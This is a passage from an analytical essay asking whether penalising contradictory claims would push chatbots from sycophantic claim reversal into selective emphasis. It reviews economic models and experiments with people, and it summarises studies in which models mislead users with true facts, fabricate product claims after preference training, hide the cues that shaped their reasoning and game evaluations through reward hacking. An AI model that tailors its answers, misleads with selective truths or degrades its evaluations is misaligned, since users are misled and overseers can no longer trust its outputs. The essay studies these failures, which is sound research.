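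Some evidence suggests that when a model changes its verdict, it also slants its supporting case. *Locating Sycophancy* describes a 2023 experiment in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, shifted models' predictions. The models' written reasoning then justified the shifted answer without mentioning the cue. Accuracy on a set of difficult tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the cue pointed to a wrong option. But the experiment doesn't show whether a model would still give a one-sided case if it couldn't change its verdict. It might do so to soften an unwelcome answer.

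Lamparth and colleagues arrive at the same three outcomes from a different direction. In a simplified mathematical case, they remove the reward for one feature of a model's answers and work out the effect on another. That other feature changes by

$$-\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}$$

where $a$ is the reward that the removed feature used to earn, $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers. If $a$ is positive, a negative correlation produces displacement, no correlation produces residue and a positive correlation produces spillover. (Lamparth and colleagues call any change "redirection", even a fall, so their use of the word doesn't always mean that the other fault got worse.)

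With this version, a developer could estimate $\rho$ before training by checking whether the answers that reverse a claim also slant their evidence. If they usually do, the formula predicts spillover. Lamparth and colleagues measured a similar correlation, between sycophancy and length, in 14,375 open-ended responses by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. The association with length was not reliable when the models gave separate yes-or-no verdicts. The correlation between claim reversal and selective emphasis could also depend on the answer's format, so a developer would need to measure it in the long answers that users read.

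On some topics, a contradiction penalty has almost nothing to act on because a model refuses every user or takes the same position with everyone, as some of the systems Timoneda tested did on abortion and climate change. The penalty would leave any selective emphasis in those answers unchanged.

### Paying for the part of the job that is easy to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, some of them hard to measure. One example is paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

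In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker chooses how much of each task to do, weighing the pay against a private cost $C$. The outcome turns on $C_{12}$, which is how much doing more of one task raises the cost of doing a little more of the other. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for test results draws teachers away from everything else. If it is negative, they are complements, and the same payment gets more of both. For a case in which the employer can measure only the first task, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay for it:

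$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + k\,\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the employer gains from a little more of each task, $k$ is the worker's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task gets harder for the worker as they do more of it. The employer should pay less for test results as the tasks become closer substitutes, and in some cases should pay nothing for them.

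The model of tailoring has the same structure. Its cost is $(r^2 + e^2)/2 + g\,r\,e$, so $C_{12} = g$. The chatbot earns 1 for each unit of selective emphasis and $1 - L$ for each unit of claim reversal. The developer wants less of both, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ become the harms they cause. The numerator of the fraction then shows that a small penalty is worthwhile as long as the harm from claim reversal exceeds $g$ times the harm from selective emphasis. For $g = 0.5$, this is the two-to-one threshold above.

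Holmstrom and Milgrom leave the sign of $C_{12}$ open in their general model, but for much of the paper they assume that the worker divides a single pool of effort among the tasks. Raising pay for one task must then draw attention away from the others. People who cite the paper for the general lesson that measuring one thing damages the rest are relying on that assumption. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which applied the idea to AI, makes the more cautious claim that focusing on the measurable task "may degrade performance on the unmeasurable". Its example is a self-driving car whose designer can easily reward a fast, legal journey but struggles to reward making room for other drivers.

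In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an optimised AI system will put too little effort into any quality that its evaluation leaves out, and they say this holds for every current method of alignment training. Balanced emphasis would be such a quality under a contradiction penalty. Their proof assumes, however, that the system has a fixed budget of effort, so effort spent on what the evaluation covers must be taken from something else. They accept that an uncovered quality can benefit when it is correlated with a covered one, but argue that some shortfall will remain.

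The assumption of a fixed budget fits some tasks better than others. A system can't use the same computing time to check two calculations. But telling the truth about job losses takes one sentence, and writing it doesn't reduce the system's capacity to present the other facts fairly. The proof also compares the system with an ideal one, not with the same system before the penalty. A chatbot could therefore fall short of the ideal on emphasis, as Wang and Huang predict, even if the penalty left its emphasis unchanged or improved it.

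### What Goodhart's law predicts

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. Its counterpart in machine learning is reward hacking, a form of specification gaming that *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists as a possible source of sycophantic agreement. The law applies to a contradiction penalty because consistency of claims is a proxy for the absence of tailoring, but this doesn't mean that selective emphasis will rise.

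Before the penalty, claim reversal and selective emphasis are equal in every row of the table, so a developer could count contradictions to find exactly how much selective emphasis there was. After the penalty, claim reversal is 0%, 50% or 80% of selective emphasis, depending on $g$. The count is then a worse guide to selective emphasis in all three cases, even the one in which both kinds of tailoring fell. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to distrust a low contradiction count after training, but developers can't use the law to work out which outcome they have.

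Lamparth and colleagues prove a similar point about reward models. Developers often check a corrected reward model by scoring it on a fixed set of answers. No such score can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even when the true quality of every answer is known. The difference appears only in answers from a model trained on the corrected reward, and only if someone measures the other biases too. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a shift.

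Training might also produce answers that are hard to check for contradictions. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable systems will start to degrade the evaluation itself, for example by producing output that is harder to assess. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a crude human example, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The simplest way to defeat a contradiction check is to be vague. "The effect on jobs depends on many factors" conflicts with almost nothing, so a chatbot could lower its contradiction count by making fewer definite claims. Users would get less information, though not necessarily slanted answers.

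### Does a chatbot have separate channels at all?

The two-channel model assumes that training can adjust claim reversal and selective emphasis independently. But a neural network may instead learn a more general tendency, such as siding with the user, that produces both.

Part of this objection is to describing a chatbot as making choices. Wang and Huang require only that a system behaves as if it were maximising something, which is also the standard way economists defend their models of consumers. Training can make a chatbot's behaviour track the reward without the chatbot working out how to maximise it.

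The rest of the objection changes the prediction. Suppose training could only move $r$ and $e$ up or down together. With $g = 0.5$ and a penalty of 0.5, both would fall from 0.67 to 0.5, which is spillover. The same reward produces displacement when the channels are separate. But the chatbot would then earn a reward of 0.375, and it could earn 0.5 by dropping claim reversal entirely and relying on selective emphasis. Further training would favour separating the two, if the network can do it. A short training run might therefore show spillover, while a longer one might show displacement.

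Experiments on models' internals give mixed support for a general tendency. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering direction, to its activations. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction intended to reduce sycophancy turned out to capture agreement in general. Under neutrally worded prompts, it cut the model's agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30%. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona directions reduce sycophancy about as well as directions designed for that purpose, which also suggests a broad trait.

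*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that steering three models could increase sycophantic agreement without affecting genuine agreement or praise, and could also adjust praise separately. Selective emphasis may likewise be separable from claim reversal, but the experiment compared only agreement and praise. The researchers also intervened directly in the models, and training alone may have different effects.

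Even if a contradiction penalty teaches a general tendency, it may not be the one developers want. A chatbot could learn to stop tailoring, or it could learn to agree less often with everyone, including users who are right. *SWAY* (2026) found something similar with instructions instead of training. Telling models not to be sycophantic made a Llama model agree with users more, while two Claude models overcorrected and became more likely to disagree than they were without the instruction.

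## What happens when speakers may not lie but may choose which truths to tell?

Outside model training, researchers can bar or punish lying and watch what speakers do instead. Their results bear on contradiction penalties because a ban on falsehood is stricter. True statements never contradict each other, but a chatbot can also avoid contradiction by telling every user the same falsehood. If speakers still choose which truths to tell under the ban, that behaviour should also persist under the penalty.

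### A simulated chatbot that can only report true facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, the true answer is that they are. The user is an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a probability. Each round has four steps:

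1. The user states an opinion, which depends on her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points towards the true answer with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives the report that best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
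4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

The researchers compared a fabricating version of the bot, which can misreport a fact to please the user, with a factual version, which can only choose which of two true facts to pass on. When both facts are unwelcome to the user, the factual bot still has to report one of them.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The user started out 50% confident in the false answer, and a conversation counted as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence in that answer ever reached at least 99%.

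Half of the conversations with the fabricating bot spiralled at π = 1, because the bot confirms whatever the user happens to say first. The factual bot caused fewer spirals overall, but its rate still rose with π and was already significantly higher than an impartial bot's at π = 0.1.

The table below shows the chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer if the conversation has no time limit. The figures are original calculations from the simulation's settings, not published results. Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12. The rates over 100 rounds can't be higher than these.

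| Probability of a sycophantic reply (π) | Fabricating bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

At π = 0.1, the factual bot adds only about half a percentage point, which the researchers could detect because they ran so many conversations. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7 as a rough range for π in real models, based on the SycEval benchmark. But SycEval counts answers that change after a rebuttal, not how often a model chooses facts to please the user.

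The factual bot misleads by making a run of misleading facts more likely to continue. Suppose π is 1. A user who says that vaccines are dangerous hears a misleading fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot, because only one of the bot's two facts has to be misleading. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears a fact that points to the truth 84% of the time. At the start she is equally likely to say either, so the two effects cancel out and 60% of the facts she hears point to the truth, as with an impartial bot. But if misleading facts come to outnumber the others by three, her belief in the true answer falls to 23%, and the next fact is then more likely to mislead her than not.

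The protection also depends on the bot having few facts to choose from. With ten facts per round instead of two, the factual bot could find a misleading one more than 99% of the time and would do nearly as much harm as the fabricating bot. On a question like the minimum wage, a chatbot has far more than two facts available.

Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimates that rate, π, along with the answer to the question. Spirals became much rarer with both bots. The fabricating bot still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the user soon noticed that the bot's reports tracked her opinions, and she discounted the reports. The factual bot's spiral rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the impartial bot's from π = 0.2. For this wary user,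 the factual bot was more dangerous than the fabricating one. The researchers suspect that selecting facts leaves weaker statistical evidence than inventing them.

The danger to a wary user is small in absolute terms. By Bayes' rule, a user who correctly understands how the bot behaves will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she initially thought possible. Real users don't understand their chatbots this well. Chandra and colleagues cite transcripts of two people who kept spiralling after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, and studies in which some participants noticed the sycophancy and considered it acceptable or even desirable.

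The simulation can't show whether a ban on lying makes a model more selective about which truths it tells, because the researchers fixed π in advance and used the same values for both bots. Experiments with people are more useful, since people can change their behaviour in response to a penalty.

### Do people evade more when lying costs them?

The closest test is *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2009), in which 240 students played a game in pairs. The sender learned which of two payoff tables applied, and could name the right table, name the wrong one, or pay a fee to stay silent, set at 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.5 in others. The receiver then chose an action that decided what both players earned. Whenever one earned 5 points, the other earned 1, so the sender gained by misleading the receiver. In half of the sessions, the receiver could also punish the sender by cutting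 both players' earnings to zero after seeing the outcome.

Receivers punished in 47% of the rounds in which they had believed a lie (42% with the higher fee). When they had wrongly doubted a true message, which cost them just as much, they punished in only 18% of rounds (4% with the higher fee).

The table shows what senders did with and without the threat of punishment. The rows for lies and truths are approximate because they combine the published rates of silence and of truthful messages.

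| What the sender did | Fee of 0.1: no punishment → punishment | Fee of 0.5: no punishment → punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 10% → 22% | 10% → 18% |
| Lied | 43% → 27% | 41% → 36% |
| Told the truth | 46% → 50% | 48% → 46% |

Punishment did raise evasion. With the lower fee, lies fell by 16 points, while silence rose by about 12 and truth-telling by 4. With the higher fee, silence rose by more than lies fell. Punishment therefore shifted senders from lying to silence instead of selective emphasis. A silent sender told the receiver nothing, so the closest equivalent in a chatbot is a refusal or a vague answer.

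Incentives explain much of the shift. Once receivers could punish, senders facing the lower fee averaged 2.64 points for staying silent, 2.28 for lying and 1.73 for telling the truth. With the higher fee, silence and lying earned almost the same. Scruples probably played a part too. The students who punished lies most often as receivers were more truthful than the others as senders, and they stayed silent about twice as often.

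Receivers still trusted the remaining messages more when they could punish. Trust rose from 55% to 77% with the lower fee and from 57% to 72% with the higher one. A penalty can therefore increase evasion while making the remaining statements more reliable.

*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) varied whether speakers could be vague and left the consequences of lying unchanged. In its game, a leader knew whether a joint project had no value, a middling value or a high one. The leader decided whether to contribute and sent a message about the value, and the follower then decided whether to contribute. When the value was middling, both players earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but if only the leader contributed, the follower earned 100 and the leader 30. Leaders therefore had a reason to hide a middling value.

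Some leaders had to name a single value, while others could also name several values or send a blank message. When the value was middling, leaders who had to be precise named a false value 72% of the time, compared with 32% for leaders who could be vague. Vague messages accounted for the whole difference, as the share of leaders who named the exact true value stayed at 28%.

This suggests that people treat lies and vagueness as substitutes, and substitution usually works in both directions. Penalising lies should then produce more vagueness, as it produced more silence in the game with punishment. But Serra-Garcia and colleagues didn't test a penalty. They also cite an earlier experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, in which requiring messages to include the truth led to more efficient outcomes than unrestricted talk. As in the simulation, a ban on falsehood can help even if it doesn't stop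 evasion.

Neither game let anyone mislead with a true and specific statement. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied this behaviour, called paltering. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Everyone could answer honestly, with a 30% chance of earning a $1 bonus. One group could instead lie and say that the car had never had problems, with an 80% chance of the bonus. The other group could instead say, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started the previous week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, with a 60% chance of the bonus.

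More people chose the misleading truth (71%) than the lie (55%), although the lie paid better. If the misleading-truth group represents a world where nobody can lie, barring lies left more buyers with a false impression. The comparison is imperfect because nobody could choose between lying and telling a misleading truth, so the experiment doesn't show how many liars would switch if lying were penalised.

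Rogers and colleagues also tested how well paltering works. In their experiment, 80 students played the sellers of a piece of land and trained assistants played the buyers. The land was worth most to a commercial developer, and every buyer was secretly one. When sellers asked about this, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some said truthfully that they had only developed residential property before.

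| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | $53.6 million | 92% |
| Misleading but true | $46.5 million | 8% |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% |

The difference between misleading with the truth and lying was not statistically significant, though with fewer than 30 sellers per group the experiment could have missed a modest one. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers told them the truth. Then their trust in buyers who had misled them with true statements fell almost as far as their trust in those who had lied.

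Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Three of her co-authors report that she had no part in collecting the data for either of these experiments, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the paper's data.

### Shouldn't a sceptical listener see through it?

The main counterargument is that listeners can treat an omission as bad news. The economist Paul Milgrom set it out in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose sellers have products graded 1 to 5 for quality, with all grades equally common. A seller can prove the grade or keep quiet, but can't fake it. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, they will value a silent seller's product at 3, so sellers with grades 4 and 5 will speak up. The remaining silent sellers then average 2, which gives those with grade 3 a reason to speak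 up. That lowers the average to 1.5, so those with grade 2 speak up too. Only the worst sellers stay silent, and buyers know it. Selective disclosure therefore unravels, and a ban on lying is enough to reveal every grade.

In the laboratory, withholding often doesn't unravel. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game of this kind in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* and found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Withholding worked because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

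The followers in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' game made a similar mistake. Leaders usually announced a high value outright, so the message "middling or high" was rarely good news. When a leader contributed and sent that message, a rational follower should have kept the money, but 71% of followers contributed. I don't think this clearly shows that vagueness fooled them. When the leader contributed and openly said the value was middling, 74% of followers also contributed if vague messages were available, compared with 33% if leaders had to be precise. Followers may have stopped paying attention to messages.

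Chatbot users are in a worse position than Milgrom's buyers, who know that each seller has one grade and could prove it. A user asking about the minimum wage doesn't know which facts the chatbot could have mentioned, and a short answer has to leave out most of them, so the user can infer little from an omission. Buyers also know that every seller wants to look good, whereas users trying to correct for sycophancy would have to be most suspicious of the answers they find most agreeable. Since users rarely see what the chatbot told someone else, they get little of the feedback that made the receivers in the laboratory more careful.

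### What carries over to chatbots?

The evidence about listeners applies fairly well to chatbots. One true sentence misled the sellers in the land experiment, and a chatbot can easily write one like it. Chatbots may be more persuasive than the trained buyers because they can draw on many more facts.

The evidence about speakers carries over less well to chatbots. People avoid lying partly because they want to think of themselves as honest. Participants in the used-car experiment rated the misleading truth as much more ethical than the lie (4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale), and this difference statistically accounted for their greater willingness to use it. A chatbot may not have a similar preference. It will shift from claim reversal to selective emphasis only if training rewards the shift. The game with punishment is a better guide here, because its senders moved towards the option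 that paid best.

All of these experiments also made speakers choose one message per turn. A speaker couldn't lie and stay silent in the same round, so the more rounds they spent on one, the fewer they had left for the other. A chatbot can reverse a claim and slant its evidence in the same answer, so these games are poor evidence on whether a contradiction penalty would produce spillover.

Unravelling depends on scepticism from the audience that shapes the speaker's behaviour. In Milgrom's model, sellers disclose their grades because sceptical buyers would otherwise pay them less. A chatbot's behaviour changes mainly in training, so users' scepticism has little effect on it unless the raters who compare its answers are sceptical too.

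## Do raters reward answers that emphasise what the user already believes?

A rater who compares two answers to one prompt can't see the chatbot's answers to other users. Suppose a user says she is conservative and asks whether raising the minimum wage leads to job losses. The rater reads her message, an answer that puts job losses first and perhaps a balanced one, and everything in both answers is accurate. The answer a left-leaning user got, which puts higher incomes first, goes to a different rater or isn't rated at all.

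Missing evidence is a little easier to notice. If the balanced answer mentions that poverty would fall, the rater can see that the jobs-first answer doesn't, though she may assume it was left out to keep the answer focused. If both answers leave poverty out, only a rater who already knew the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would notice. This happens more often as slanted answers become more common. When half of a chatbot's answers are slanted, half of its pairs contain one slanted and one balanced answer, but when 88% are slanted, only 21% of pairs do.

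A contradiction check doesn't make up for this, because it compares only claims. If raters like the jobs-first answer, training will reinforce it.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons why raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may find such an answer more supportive of the user, even without sharing the user's view. Or the rater may share the view and reward the answer for seeming correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This seems at least as plausible for emphasis, because someone who already thinks minimum wages kill jobs will find nothing wrong with an answer that opens with lost jobs.

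### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training can turn a small bias in raters' choices into a large one in the chatbot's answers. Shapira and colleagues' formulas apply to any feature of an answer, including selective emphasis. The calculation below assumes, for illustration, that raters prefer an answer that emphasises the user's view over a balanced one 55% of the time.

A reward model gives each answer a score, $r$. Under the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 0 depends only on the difference between their scores:

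$$P(1 \text{ beats } 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_0)}}$$

Setting the probability to 0.55 gives the gap that the reward model learns:

$$r_1 - r_0 = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

Training then raises the chatbot's average score while limiting how far it moves from its starting behaviour. The ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $T$ loosens the limit. With $T = 0.1$, a slanted answer that scores 0.20 higher than a balanced one becomes more likely relative to it by a factor of $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4. If the two kinds of answer started out equally common, slanted answers would make up 7.4/8.4, or about 88%, of them after training.

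| Slanted answers before training | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 0.1$ | $T = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |

The table shows how much the 88% depends on the choice of $T$, which has no natural value and is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. The figure also depends on the starting mix, because training has little to amplify if the chatbot almost never slants its answers, and can't make slanting more common if the chatbot always does it.

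The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, from unlimited comparisons, and that training has reached its optimum. It gives every slanted answer the same score and every balanced answer the same lower score. Real answers differ in many ways that matter more to raters than emphasis does, and an actual training run may stop well short of the optimum.

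Without the assumption of equal scores, training can favour slanted answers even when they score lower on average. Suppose that 19 in 20 slanted answers are subtle, and raters prefer these to balanced answers 55% of the time. The twentieth omits something so obvious that 99% of raters choose the balanced answer. Slanted answers then score 0.04 lower than balanced ones on average. Yet training with $T = 0.1$ still raises the slanted share from 50% to about 88%, because it nearly eliminates the glaring answers and makes the subtle ones more common. If raters catch only gross slant, training on their preferences would therefore make a chatbot's slant subtler.

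Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. The change subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer. In the 55% example, that amount would be 0.20, the same as the gap that raters created. But this requires a program that detects agreement, and they warn that selective framing makes it hard to tell neutrality from soft endorsement. A model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to exploit its mistakes.

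### Do real ratings favour agreement?

The best-known evidence is a 2023 analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma's team found that raters were more likely to prefer answers closer to the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection such as "Are you sure?". They had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

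The direction of this gap predicted the effect of stronger selection. Shapira and colleagues had a model draft several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The questions had right answers, so the experiment shows that raters' choices can reward false agreement, but it doesn't test how reward models treat a slanted selection of facts.

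A larger analysis of human choices found a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta sampled three public datasets and kept the 41,783 cases in which the user had made at least one claim. An AI grader rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The margins in the table are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

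| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more / equally / less agreeable | Margin, contested factual claims | Margin, contested moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% / 39.6% / 24.9% | +9.8 | +14.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | 28.4% / 51.8% / 19.8% | +7.8 | +19.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% / 69.8% / 14.3% | +1.1 | +3.3 |

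When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 55% preference for agreement used in the calculation is therefore realistic. But the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between the answers. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won because it was better written.

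The Meta researchers stress that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, for example when the user has stated a correct fact (margins of +14.5 in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena). They conclude that the data weaken the usual explanation, in which people teach models to flatter. Some of the data still support that explanation. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, against −2.3 in Community Alignment. On contested factual matters, such as the effect on job losses, the two older datasets lean towards agreement by eight to ten points. A chatbot could also learn to agree from cases where the user was right, then do the same in cases where the user wasn't.

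The grader's scale also bears on emphasis, because it places answers that omit a relevant concern one step above neutral answers and one step below implicit endorsement. Some of the measured preference for agreeable answers could therefore be a preference for answers that leave something out. It's unclear how much, because the margins combine every step of the scale.

AI raters can be biased in a similar way. In a separate experiment, the Meta researchers had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values that their screening had identified as likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A check for conflicting claims would seldom detect these omissions.

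The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on an AI judge's scores. Copies trained to favour one of the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favour its opposite. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. When the researchers drew 20 values at random, some sets of instructions raised sycophancy and others lowered it. So an AI judge's instructions can introduce a bias towards agreement, but asking for a desirable quality doesn't generally do so. The experiment used no human preference data, so it isn't evidence that human raters hold these values.

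### Misleading truths after preference training

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. It compared small Llama models before and after preference training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. In its marketplace test, an assistant has information about three products while the shopper can see only the prices. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked each answer for paltering, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims.

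After the training, paltering rose by 57.8% on the marketplace test, 7.9% on a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant, and 4.1% on a political test. It is unclear from the main text whether these are percentage points, which would take a starting rate of 10% on the marketplace test to 68%, or relative increases, which would take it to 16%. The figures measure how often an AI judge flagged an answer as misleading, not how far the answer leaned towards the user's opinion.

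The marketplace figure is also a poor guide to politics. A shopper wants to hear that the cheapest product has the feature she asked for, so the assistant can please her without knowing her beliefs. On the political test, the rise was much smaller, and vague wording increased more (9.8%) than paltering did.

Outright falsehoods also increased. When the product lacked the feature, the share of answers in which the assistant claimed it was there rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information either way, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Preference training therefore didn't replace lies with misleading truths, but the experiment didn't penalise lies. In the two-channel model, a larger reward for pleasing the user can raise both kinds of tailoring whether they are substitutes or complements, so this result can't distinguish displacement from spillover.

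The ratings do show that misleading answers can satisfy people. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction score. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each fault reduced the benefit shoppers got from their eventual choice. During training, paltering's estimated harm nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89, making it the most harmful of the four faults. The estimated harm of unverified claims barely changed (0.58 to 0.53).

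Raters may also struggle to penalise paltering because they disagree about what it is. Liang and colleagues asked people to mark the same four faults in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70–90% of the time, but with so little agreement a majority can be narrow. A reward model trained on many such raters would get only a weak signal against misleading emphasis, even if most of them disapproved of it.

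### Was the agreement there before the raters?

Preference training comes after pretraining and after instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example prompts and answers. If raters are the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before preference training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared published versions of three model families from each training stage, testing them on facts, opinions and personal advice. The instruction-tuned versions already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the versions that had also gone through preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and didn't increase it in the other five.

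The opinion test is the closest to political tailoring. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

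SmolLM3's score stayed flat, but at 92% it had little room to rise, so this is weak evidence about the effect of raters. Tülu 3's score rose by seven points at the preference stage, the largest such increase in the study. OLMo 3's score rose mainly after preference training, in a final stage that uses no raters and rewards answers a program can verify as correct.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. For every model, the four datasets with the highest scores came from instruction tuning. They treat this as suggestive, not as proof of cause. Raters could still have had an influence, because if chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote some of the example answers, those answers could reflect earlier raters' tastes.

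The dispute has lasted partly because researchers count different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that recent studies place the origin variously at pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Its researchers point out that counting changed answers mixes how strongly a user's claim influences a model with how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the two separately, using multiple-choice questions. For the model's own answer $a$ and the answer $x$ that the user suggests, the model's initial lead is

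$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x)$$

where $p_0$ is the probability the model gives to each option before it reads the suggestion. The "push" is how much of that lead disappears afterwards. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Across 13 versions of models from five families, every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved these models more than an unreliable person's. Pretrained models mostly did not drop an answer just because the user objected, but every later version did.

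Political tailoring by emphasis probably has more in common with the first behaviour, since the user's politics are in the prompt before the model answers. A push too small to change an answer leaves no conflicting claims. If the model answers with only a letter, the push is visible only in the probabilities. In a longer answer, it might lead the model to drop a caveat or move a figure to the front, though the experiment didn't test this.

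Developers' choices can also make models agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned models to sound warmer. When users stated a wrong belief along with the question, the warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

If much of the tailoring was present before models were trained on raters' judgements, tailoring by emphasis is more likely to be left over from that earlier stage than to be caused by penalising contradictions. For the penalty to push models towards emphasis, raters would have to reward slanted answers over balanced ones.

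### Agreement in general or emphasis in particular?

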